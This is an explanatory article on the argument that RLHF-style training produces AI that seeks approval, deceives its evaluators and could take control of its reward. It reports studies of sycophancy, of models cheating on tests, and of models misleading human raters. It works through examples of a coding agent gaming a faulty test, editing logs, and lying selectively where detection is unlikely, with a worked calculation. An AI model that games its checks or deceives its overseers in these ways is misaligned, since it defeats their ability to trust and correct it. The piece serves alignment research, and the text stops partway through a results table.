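# The argument that human-feedback training on diverse tasks produces approval-maximizing agents

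## How human-feedback training works and what the 2022 argument says

Companies that build large language models finish them with reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. In the early 2020s the scores came mainly from human judgments, so the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote about this kind of training in July 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She argued that scaling it up and applying it to many different tasks would probably produce a system that does whatever earns the highest rating, even against its designers' wishes, and that such a system would seize control of its own ratings once it could.

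The argument contains three questions that are easy to confuse: whether training rewards approval-seeking, whether a model trained this way comes to want approval, and whether wanting approval would lead it to take control. Training can reward flattery without producing a model that cares about praise, and a model could care about praise without trying to take control.

### From predicting text to earning reward

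Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a neural network's weights to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a list of federal events and other fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model after later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

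The next stage is imitation. People write good responses to sample requests (today other models often write them), and the network trains on these with the same prediction objective as before, applied only to the response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT and the state of the art when Cotra wrote. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

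Imitation only shows a model what to copy. To tell it which of its own answers are better, OpenAI collected comparisons. A contractor saw between four and nine responses to one prompt and ranked them, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to read a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and put out a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the second network's weights. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers a response $y_c$ to a response $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

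$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimize the average of $-\log P$ over the pairs that people ranked, where $y_c is the response they chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so a score has no absolute meaning.

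A reward model fitted this way predicts approval, meaning the grader's favorable judgment, which is not the same as success at the task. A grader is whoever or whatever scores the output, such as a person, a reward model, another AI or an automatic test. Approval was noisy even in this fairly careful project. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward models matched the preferences of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time. OpenAI also knew that what it rewarded differed from what it wanted. Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

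In the last stage, the model practices through reinforcement learning. The policy is the trained network, seen as a rule that turns what it observes into actions. The reward is the number that the training process assigns to behavior and uses to update the policy. An episode is one complete run at a task, and it may bring one reward or several. InstructGPT's episodes were very short. The policy wrote one response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this stage and no new human labels, since the reward model scored the responses in place of the contractors.

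The simplest algorithm for turning scores into changes to the weights is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\,G_t\right],\qquad G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}$$

- $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to them: the direction in which to nudge the weights to raise a quantity fastest.
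- $J(\theta)$ is the return the policy can expect from an episode with those weights.
- $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$ is a trajectory, the record of one episode. $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy and its environment produce together, each weighted by its probability.
- $t$ counts steps, and $T$ is the last one.
- $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (for a language model, the prompt plus the text so far), and $a_t$ is the action (the next token).
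- $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state.
- $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. RLHF on language models usually sets it to 1.
- $G_t$ is the return: the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode, with $k$ counting steps ahead.

The algorithm samples some episodes, estimates the gradient from them, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

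The derivation starts with the probability of a whole trajectory, which is the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to $\theta$ then removes every term that doesn't contain $\theta$, leaving only the terms for the policy's action probabilities. The algorithm uses the reward only as a multiplier and never differentiates it, so anything that returns a number can serve as the grader. The alignment researcher Alex Turner starts his objection from this same fact, arguing that a multiplier can shape behavior without becoming something the model wants.

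Practical versions of the method subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks about a business plan and the policy writes two answers, a frank one that scores 1 and a flattering one that scores 2. Subtracting the average of 1.5 gives the frank answer a multiplier of −0.5 and the flattering answer a multiplier of +0.5. The update then makes flattery of that kind slightly more likely and frankness slightly less likely. The calculation doesn't include the reason the flattering answer scored higher, which may even be that it was the better answer.

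Ouyang and colleagues used a refinement called proximal policy optimization, which limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. They also penalized the policy for drifting away from the model that imitation had produced. This penalty guards against over-optimization. The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, so a policy optimized too strongly against it will find answers that score well but that the contractors wouldn't like.

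### Magma and Alex

Cotra calls her extension of this method human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). A developer trains one powerful network on many kinds of hard tasks at once, using reinforcement learning from human judgments and other measures of performance. She chose HFDT because it needed no new ideas. A team could have started immediately if it had an untrained network of the right size, enough computing power and the money to hire many people.

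Her illustration is a company, Magma, that wants a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do from a desk. For simplicity, Alex takes an image of a computer screen as input and outputs keystrokes. It first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Reinforcement learning follows, on a huge range of episodes in which Alex solves competition mathematics, plays chess and StarCraft, writes software, answers questions and gives business advice. The rewards combine human opinion with measurement. For example, Alex might be rewarded for software that runs fast, has no bugs that a compiler or reviewer catches, and looks well made to an expert. In some games Alex has a chance to cheat unnoticed, and Magma may give a win by cheating a far lower reward than an honest loss. Training aims to raise Alex's return, $G_t$ in the formula above, which counts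 only rewards that arrive before the episode ends.

The story has two phases. In the lab phase, Magma keeps Alex on its own servers, away from the live internet, and can shut it down or roll it back. In the deployment phase, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the outside world and has them do research, including on better chips and better versions of Alex. Training continues throughout, based on how well the copies perform. But the copies think much faster than people, and their work makes them more numerous and more capable, so Magma's staff can no longer follow what they are doing. Cotra compares the staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. The staff end up grading the copies on coarse signs, such as whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off.

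Cotra did not expect events to follow this scenario in detail. In 2022, she thought the most likely path had slower progress, more division of labor between models, and no real line between training and deployment. She used the simple scenario because it is easier to reason about and because she thought its conclusions would carry over to messier cases. She also thought it was the more likely route if transformative AI (AI that sets off an explosion in science and technology) came soon. She put the chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years at more than 5%.

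### Three assumptions

The conclusion rests on three assumptions, and Cotra does not treat them alike.

The "racing forward" assumption is that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The "HFDT scales far" assumption is that applying the same basic recipe to larger models and harder tasks eventually produces models that can advance frontier science on their own. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

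Cotra adopts the "racing forward" and "naive safety effort" assumptions for the sake of analysis, and says outright that she is not making them because she believes them. Discussions of takeover tend to turn into discussions of how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to know first what would happen if nobody did anything special. She does worry that both assumptions could prove roughly accurate under competitive pressure. She finds the third assumption, "HFDT scales far", plausible enough to be worth examining, but does not defend it.

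Magma takes reasonable care even though its safety effort is called "naive." Its raters reward ethical behavior and penalize deceit. Its researchers look for bad behavior, build training cases that tempt Alex into it, penalize it, and then check on new cases whether it has stopped. Cotra expects this to work on prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and the accidental deletion of a codebase. The assumption excludes any technique that companies had not already used successfully on leading models in 2022, including training on a model's internal computation and advanced schemes in which AI systems help human supervisors keep up with what they supervise. A reader who thinks companies will use these techniques disputes the assumption but may still accept every inference that follows from it.

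### The argument in five steps

Cotra's own numbering differs slightly from the one below: she splits competence into two items and folds generalization into the seizure of control.

1. Competence. Training on many hard tasks gives Alex a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make creative plans toward distant goals. Magma selects for both, since it couldn't automate research without them. This is a premise of the argument, and everything after it is supposed to follow.
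2. Situational awareness. Alex comes to know that it is a model, how its training works and who judges it. Cotra thinks this would take no brilliant insight. Human ratings are full of information about what raters look for, machine-learning research is one of the jobs Magma wants done, and Alex can read. She likens it to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. GPT-3, her example of a model near the other end of the scale, could say when prompted that OpenAI had trained it, but could not reliably predict text about its own architecture.
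3. Incentive. Raters make systematic mistakes, so in some training situations deceiving them earns more reward than honesty does. A capable, situationally aware model can tell which situations these are. The best-scoring policy therefore looks safe and helpful throughout, and knowingly goes against human intent where that pays. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
4. Generalization. Training pushes Alex toward that policy, and because the tasks are so varied, what Alex learns is a broad strategy that it can apply in new circumstances. It carries the strategy into deployment, where the circumstances are very new indeed.
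5. Seizure of control. As the copies grow more capable and human oversight weakens, taking over the process that determines reward comes to offer more expected reward than continuing to please the people who run it.

The incentive step concerns which behavior training rewards, the generalization step concerns what goals the model develops, and the last step concerns how it acts on them. By "incentivized," Cotra means only that Alex would receive more reward for playing the training game than for behaving in other ways. The first two steps are easy to confuse because the word sounds like a claim about Alex's motives. Cotra also believes that gradient descent would find this pattern of behavior, but she argues for that separately.

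The conclusion also doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward. Cotra finds it very plausible that training would leave Alex with some other, stranger set of motives, much as humans were selected for genetic fitness but came to want companionship and prestige. She argues that Alex could also satisfy most such motives better with humans out of the way. A critic who shows that models don't come to want approval therefore still has to address this second route to takeover.

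She claims that if all three assumptions are true, a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not, though she is not confident of even this conditional claim. Without conditioning on those assumptions, she calls takeover the best-guess default if no one makes specific efforts to prevent it, but says it is not certain. She does not say that takeover is inherently very hard to avoid. Someone who expects companies to slow down, or to find better methods of oversight, could accept all of her reasoning and still expect things to go well.

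### Training in 2025 and 2026

The largest change to the recipe since InstructGPT is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and his collaborators named in 2024. A checking program replaces the reward model. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs unit tests (small automatic checks) on code. The policy tries each problem many times, and the update makes passing attempts more likely. DeepSeek R1, the open model that popularized the method in early 2025, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of training compute. Many runs that use this method also drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because a checking program is harder to over-optimize than a reward model.

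Developers still use human ratings. The last stage of R1's training used both problems with checkable answers and reward models fitted to preferences. Other language models now do much of the judging that contractors once did. Depending on the task, the labels in a training run today may come from a person, a reward model, an AI judge or a test script.

Another change is more directly relevant to the "one model, many tasks" part of HFDT. According to Lambert, several developers now use reinforcement learning to train copies of a model in separate domains, then train a single student to match all the specialist teachers. Kimi K3 used nine teachers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. The final model is as general as Alex was meant to be, but much of its reinforcement learning happened in separate, narrower domains. Developers disagree about the method.

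Situational awareness was a forecast in 2022, but there is now direct evidence of it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that checkpoints of several leading models have reasoned about what their grader wants without special prompting. This supports step 2 but doesn't by itself show that the models have the grader's approval as a goal.

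Current training still falls within the scope of the 2022 argument, since HFDT included automatic rewards from the start. Cotra mentions game scores, whether code compiles and how much computation a task used. An automatic test has no beliefs to manipulate, so the examples of flattering or misleading a rater apply to it less well, though a model can still pass a test without doing the job. She focused on human feedback because people disagreed about it. Many researchers already accepted that fully automatic rewards carried a high risk of misalignment, but were mostly optimistic about human feedback. She agreed that adding human feedback was an improvement, but thought the default version of it was still highly dangerous.

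## What it means for an agent to maximize approval

Cotra's argument concerns a model that seeks the highest rating it can get, but this description leaves the model's exact goal open. Several events occur between the model finishing a task and training updating its weights, and the model could aim for any one of them. These events nearly always occur together in ordinary training, but much of the dispute over the argument is about cases where some occur without the others.

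### From the task to the update

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If all goes well, the agent writes a function that works, the grader comes to believe that it works, the grader gives it a high rating, the training software records a number, and the algorithm uses that number to strengthen the behavior. Each event normally causes the next, but each can also occur without the one before it.

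| Event | How it can part from the event before | What an agent aiming at it might do |
|---|---|---|
| The function works | | Fix every bug, including those nobody would notice |
| The grader believes it works | The bug appears only for years the grader never tries | Hide the bug |
| The grader rates it highly | The grader also cares about style | Play to the grader's taste |
| The software records a high number | A fault changes the log | Edit the log |
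| The update strengthens the behavior | Other attempts scored higher still | Overwrite the value that the algorithm reads |

The last gap can occur without any tampering, because the update depends on how a score compares with the baseline. An agent could also tamper at this point. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers an agent that finds a bug and overwrites the reward that the algorithm uses, while the tests still fail and the log still shows a low score. Exploiting that bug would not help an agent that wanted a good score in the log.

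*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether models will fake good behavior to gain power, divides the process in much the same way. Data about the model's behavior goes into an evaluation, which yields a reward. A computer stores the reward, and the algorithm uses it to change the weights. Carlsmith usually treats all of these as one thing, "reward on the episode", because they are so closely linked in training. But he warns that models pursuing different parts of the process might behave very differently in new situations. One might tamper with the sensors, another manipulate the person or reward model doing the evaluation, and another change numbers in a database.

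The task and the number can part most easily when a model grades itself. If its own grade serves as its reward, giving itself top marks pays best whatever the quality of the answer. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, work out formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly beats working on the task. ("Wireheading" is an old name for stimulating one's own reward signal directly.)

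Strictly speaking, approval is a person's good opinion of the agent's work, which comes between the work itself and the log entry that records the rating. An agent that valued this opinion would have no direct reason to edit the log, because a forged entry wouldn't make the person think better of its work. An agent that valued the entry would have a direct reason to forge it. So "it wants approval" and "it wants reward" imply different behavior, though people often use them interchangeably.

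Picking one event doesn't settle the goal. A model might care about reward on the current episode or about its reward over all time. Carlsmith thinks people too readily infer the second from the first, although training directly pressures models only toward the first. The model might care about the reward it will actually receive, or about the reward it would receive if developers happened to use this episode for training. It might care how the current grader will judge it, or how the 2023 grader would have judged it. Carlsmith thinks models are less likely to care about an old grader, since training would penalize a model that kept following an outdated standard. Redwood Research also considers agents that care only about the return on a single action, or about keeping their influence after deployment. A model might even care what a hypothetical panel of evaluators would think, in which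 case it is unclear what it would gain by interfering with the real ones. Carlsmith calls this "extremely messy" and would rather have experiments than more speculation.

### Names for behavior, choices and reasons

Specification gaming is the behavior of scoring well through an unintended solution. In a standard example, an agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners learned to loop around and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent did not need a concept of a grader or of training to do this.

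The term "reward tampering" also describes behavior, namely changing the mechanism that produces or records the reward. In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao (2022) distinguishes three ways an agent can do this. It can feed the reward function false inputs, for instance by interfering with a sensor, it can rewrite the function, or it can set the reward signal directly on its way into the learning algorithm. When the grader is a person, tampering is hard to distinguish from ordinary deception, since a false progress report also corrupts what the grader sees.

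Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices. Such an agent gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to obtain it. Tampering with the reward mechanism isn't enough to qualify, because, as Quintin Pope remarks in a note to the essay, an AI might want control of the button that delivers reward just to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

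By contrast, Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor that watches a deployed model. By this definition, the boat isn't a reward-seeker, however many points it collects. Reward-seeking can vary with the setting, so the same model may follow rough rules about what users like in ordinary chat but think explicitly about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training environments.

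An agent can meet either definition without meeting the other. If it adjusts its comments to suit the grader but would never give up a working function to get a forged score, it is reward-seeking but not a reward optimizer. An agent could also be a reward optimizer without being reward-seeking, if its habits reliably led it to reward but involved no representation of a grader. So evidence that models attend to their graders doesn't by itself refute Turner, who argues only that training is unlikely to make reward a model's main goal.

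As Cotra uses the phrase, a model plays the training game if it has situational awareness and is willing to go against its designers' intent to get a higher score. Carlsmith's usage is slightly broader. He counts any model that understands the training process and deliberately aims at some part of it, even if the designers' intent and a higher score never conflict. Even this broader sense is narrower than reward-seeking, which also includes trying to score well with graders outside training.

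A model playing the training game will behave differently depending on how it is graded. Cotra argues that if the developer hires more thoughtful raters, the incentive shifts to manipulating those raters. If the developer sets up artificial situations that tempt the model to misbehave, the incentive shifts to working out how likely it is that the current situation is artificial. Wherever the grading is exactly right, the model scores best by doing the job properly, so it could play the game for a long time without gaming any specification.

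Turner has complained that people use "reward hacking" to mean both specification gaming and what he calls reward optimization, in which an AI tries to raise the numerical reward for its own sake. For example, the AI might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for an input that maximizes its reward model's score. Reports that a new model "reward hacks" usually describe something like hardcoding the answers to tests, but a reader may conclude that the model wants reward. Turner regards the cases observed so far as almost pure specification gaming.

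*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum essay, draws a different distinction, between misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens in training, when a model scores well on the reward function $R$ through a strategy that would have scored badly on $R'$, the reward function that the developers would ideally have used. Task gaming happens when a model cheats at a task it has been given, for example by overwriting the tests it is supposed to pass. Either can occur without the other. A model that became sycophantic because its reward model favored flattery has exploited a faulty reward without cheating at any stated task. Conversely, training a model on documents about reward hacking can lead it to cheat, even though no faulty reward reinforced the cheating. Seeing a deployed model cheat is therefore weak evidence about what its training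 rewarded, let alone about what it wants.

### Ends, means and habits

A model that does aim at approval may want it for itself or for what it brings. Carlsmith calls these terminal and instrumental training-gaming, and compares them to two employees. One simply loves getting good performance reviews. The other wants good reviews in order to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. Cotra had drawn much the same line in earlier writing, with her "sycophant", a model that wants people to say it has done well, and her "schemer", which performs well because that gives it more opportunity to pursue its own aims later. (She also had a "saint", which wants what its designers want.)

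An instrumental approval-seeker can have a harmless motive. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants its designers to get raises and knows that its high scores will help them. He reserves "schemer" for a model that seeks reward in order to gain power for itself or other AIs. In the best-known version of scheming, the model scores well to protect its goals, because training would change its weights in response to a low score and might replace those goals.

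A model can flatter people without either motive. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who imagines asking an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could cheerfully say yes. Or it could say that it wants many things, in some sense of "want", and that many of them don't help humans and some would be hard to put into words. A rater would plausibly prefer the cheerful answer even if the awkward one were true. Repeated updates then make cheerful answers more likely, and this can happen even in a model that has no notion of a rater. The model develops a habit of saying agreeable things when people ask certain questions. The habit is a real fault, and training rewarded it, but the model has not come to want approval.

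Turner explains why such habits are hard to rule out. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward favors reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. A high score therefore shows only that the agent has some tendency that correlates with reward.

### A coding agent with one wrong test

The leap-year function can show how these models differ. Ten automatic tests check it, each worth one point. Nine are correct, but the tenth passes only if the function calls 1900 a leap year. It wasn't one, because a century year is a leap year only when it is divisible by 400. A grader then adds up to two points for explanatory comments in the code and scores longer ones higher, although the user asked for a one-line comment.

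A correct leap-year function with a one-line comment scores 9. Longer comments raise the score to 11. Adding a special case that returns "leap year" for 1900 raises it to 12 but makes the function wrong.

| Model | In training | Told that the grader now dislikes all comments | Convinced that scores no longer affect anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-follower | Correct function, one-line comment, a note about the bad test (9 points) | No change | No change |
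| Habit-driven model | Special case for 1900, long comments (12 points) | No change | No change |
| Terminal approval-seeker | Special case for 1900, long comments (12 points) | Drops the comments, keeps the special case | Still goes for the highest score |
| Instrumental approval-seeker | Special case for 1900, long comments (12 points) | Drops the comments, keeps the special case | Does whatever serves its other aims |

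The intent-follower would probably not remain one for long under this training. Attempts that score 12 beat attempts that score 9, so each update would push it toward special cases and long comments. Training in this example clearly rewards approval-seeking behavior, but the scores don't show which of the other three models it produces.

The habit-driven model has learned to patch whatever test fails and to write a lot, because such code scored well on earlier tasks. Its habits don't depend on what it believes about the grader, so news about the grader won't stop it from writing long comments. Only further training will. Both approval-seekers wrote long comments because they believed the grader liked them, so they stop when that belief changes. Neither has a reason to remove the special case, since the tenth test still counts.

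This works only if the news is specific. If the model is told only that the grader dislikes comments, an intent-follower might reasonably infer that users dislike them too and drop its one-line comment. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials and solved it by giving the grader and the user opposite preferences. The direction of the change also matters. If the grader's taste had moved from long comments to the single line the user wanted, both approval-seekers would have switched to the user's preference and looked better behaved than before.

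The check would miss one kind of terminal approval-seeker. A model attached to its original grader's judgment, like the model loyal to the 2023 standard in Carlsmith's example, would keep writing long comments after the change and look just like the habit-driven model.

Real models face tests like the tenth one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating, then tried it on separate coding problems whose tests contradict the request. The model cheated on 3% of one set of these problems before the training and 38% afterwards. A habit of satisfying tests would produce this rise in specification gaming, and so would either kind of approval-seeking.

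### What behavior in training can reveal

Observers can catch a departure from intent only where the grading is wrong and someone knows it. In the example, a person who reads the code will notice the line about 1900. Redwood Research suggests that developers keep some of their best oversight out of training, so that they can check the finished model against a standard it could not adapt to. This check can reveal a problem without identifying the motive, because a model with long-term aims of its own may also cheat on tests to avoid scoring lower and being changed by training.

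As long as the grader's taste stays the same, training can't distinguish a habit of writing code the grader likes from the pursuit of approval, because both produce the same code and so receive the same score and the same update. Telling them apart requires changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match, which is how Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking.

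Even then, developers cannot distinguish terminal from instrumental approval-seekers as long as the model thinks its score has consequences. Telling them apart takes something like what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated environment. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should, in theory, set its reward to the maximum. A schemer has reason to decline, because it might not be deployed if it accepts. But the model may not believe the offer. A terminal approval-seeker would also decline if it expected the developers to interrupt it and train against what it did. Acceptance is thus much more informative than refusal, and developers who train a model to refuse may only teach it to distrust them.

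Reading the model's reasoning looks like a shortcut. Many current models write out their thoughts before they act, and the coding agent might write that it should add more comments to get a higher reward. Turner lists four things that a sentence like this could reflect:

- Loose language, with "reward" standing in for "doing well".
- A pattern from pretraining, where the model learned that AIs reason about reward.
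- Instrumental reasoning, in which reward helps the model achieve something else.
- Terminal valuing of reward, which is what Turner argued against in 2022.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it maximizes approval. An intent-following model could write that it wants the grader's approval, meaning only that it uses the grader's taste as a guide to good code. A habit-driven model could write the same thing as an echo of its pretraining, while habit determined its actions. A model can also act on beliefs about its grader that it never writes down, or reason at length about its overseers and then ignore what they would prefer.

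Changing the model's beliefs narrows the possible explanations. If the model learns that the grader now hates comments, and it deletes them all even though the user's request hasn't changed, then the earlier sentence probably wasn't just loosely worded. The model could still want the reward either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

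## First premise: evaluators' mistakes make deception pay

In 2022, Cotra argued that plain honesty earns a model less reward than telling evaluators what they already believe. When evaluators are wrong about a question, they mistake truthful answers for errors and mark them down. This claim is about scores, so it can be true whatever goals the model develops.

### Where honesty loses

She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth orbits the Sun, or that species arose by natural selection, its evaluators would consider the claim a dangerous falsehood, so Alex would get more reward by denying or softening what it knew. Plantation owners in the antebellum South or climate-change deniers would punish other truths in the same way, and she would be very surprised if Magma's engineers had no such errors of their own.

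Alex can also raise its score without stating anything false. It can seem kinder or harder-working than it is, much as a barista earns more in tips by acting friendlier. It can also choose plans whose downsides people tend to overlook, for example by making Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but less able to withstand a rare shortage. Evaluators notice the efficiency at once but may not notice the fragility until long after they have graded the work.

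Cotra doesn't think behavior like this is catastrophic in the lab. Employees, advertisers and politicians do it constantly. But she worries that training would push Alex toward some strategy other than honesty, and that this strategy could lead to much worse actions once the stakes are higher.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Cotra credits as the main influence on her views, thinks the training data will favor winning approval over doing the task. He argues that human judgments never match real success perfectly, so by default there will be plenty of examples where a model did the task and people thought it hadn't, or the reverse. A model that cares only about the task will do worse on those examples than one that cares about the evaluation. Likewise, a habit that follows the grader's judgment more closely than it follows the task will score better.

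Cotra's argument depends on evaluators making systematic errors, like the Church's astronomy or the faulty leap-year test. If their mistakes were random, they would mostly cancel out over many examples, and training would not consistently reward any particular lie.

### The price of a lie

How much checking would it take to make lying unprofitable? Consider only questions on which the evaluators are wrong, and set the score for honesty at 0. A lie earns 1 if nobody detects it and costs $p$ if somebody does, which happens with probability $q$. The expected score for lying is

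$$(1-q)\cdot 1-q\cdot p \;=\; 1-(1+p)\,q,$$

which is above zero when $q<1/(1+p)$. If the penalty is 9, lying pays whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%.

Detection requires someone who knows better than the evaluator, such as a second reviewer or a later auditor. The medieval Church employed nobody who could have caught Alex lying about the solar system, so $q$ is 0 and no penalty would deter the lie.

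Suppose there are 100 such questions, the penalty is 9, and the company detects 5% of lies on each. It then adds checks that raise detection to 20% on 80 of the questions. The other 20 are hard to check, and detection there falls to 2% because the reviewers have shifted their attention elsewhere.

| Policy | Expected total before the new checks | Expected total after |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0 | 0 |
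| Always lies | +50 | −64 |
| Lies only where detection is below 10% | +50 | +16 |

The checks made indiscriminate lying a losing policy and reduced the number of questions on which the selective liar lies from 100 to 20. But the selective liar still beats the honest policy. In general, it earns the average of $\max(0,\,1-(1+p)q)$ over the questions, which is never negative and is positive as long as the model can recognize even one question where detection is unlikely enough. This is why Cotra says that honesty can at best tie. Even a tie requires a training set with no situation in which Alex could realize that deceiving people would raise its score, and she thinks achieving this would take particularly clever training schemes, extraordinary caution, or both.

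The selective policy requires some ability to tell the two groups of questions apart, though. A model without that ability would face an average detection rate of 16.4% and would do best by being honest. If it could only guess, it would gain 0.8 for each lie on a hard-to-check question and lose 1 for each lie on a well-checked one, so it would benefit only if more than about 56% of its lies were on hard-to-check questions. A developer can therefore discourage deception by hiding where the checks are weak, as well as by adding checks.

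The penalty for getting caught also depends on what Alex did. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra lists cruder ways for Alex to raise its score, such as editing the log of its actions before evaluators see it, or showing contractors a fake instruction to press "thumbs up" as an attention check. She is unsure how often Alex would try these in the lab. People would find them far more alarming than flattery, and might begin a large retraining effort if they discovered them.

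Training reinforces lies that evaluators miss and discourages lies they catch, so a policy could learn to lie where evaluators are unlikely to notice without ever calculating $q$. The next premise covers whether training actually finds the policy with the highest reward.

### How often reward models favor a mistake

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models score endorsing a user's mistake above correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

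So on most prompts the reward models scored the correction higher. This still fits Cotra's premise, which requires only that honesty sometimes earn less reward than deception. The policy that earns the most reward would correct the user on most prompts and agree with the user's mistake on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also worked out how training turns a difference in reward into a change in behavior. They analyze the standard setup, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales, where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes toward reward. If the starting model agrees with the user's mistake in a fraction $a$ of its responses, the fraction after training, $a'$, satisfies

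$$a'-a=\frac{a(1-a)}{Z}\,\big(m_1-m_0\big),$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over responses that agree, $m_0$ is the average over responses that correct, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. Suppose the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction. With $\beta=1$, agreement rises to 54%. With $\beta=3$, it rises to 90%. A model that never agreed to begin with would not change, because $a$ would be 0.

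To test the prediction, the researchers had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of responses per prompt increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward had favored it and fell on the others.

The reward model's bias toward agreement comes from the human comparisons it is trained on, but raters preferring agreement in most pairs isn't enough to cause it. In the simplest version of the theory, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. If raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 on nine pairs out of ten, and prefer the correction by 95 to 5 on the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.11. The learned reward then favors correction on average, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones.

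### From a faulty reward to a misled person

An answer that a reward model overrates might still look wrong to a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by today's standards. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to people's evaluations of this task and one fitted to general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually check a program with a couple of simple tests of their own.

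They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, and paid them more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten minutes for each program. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
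|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
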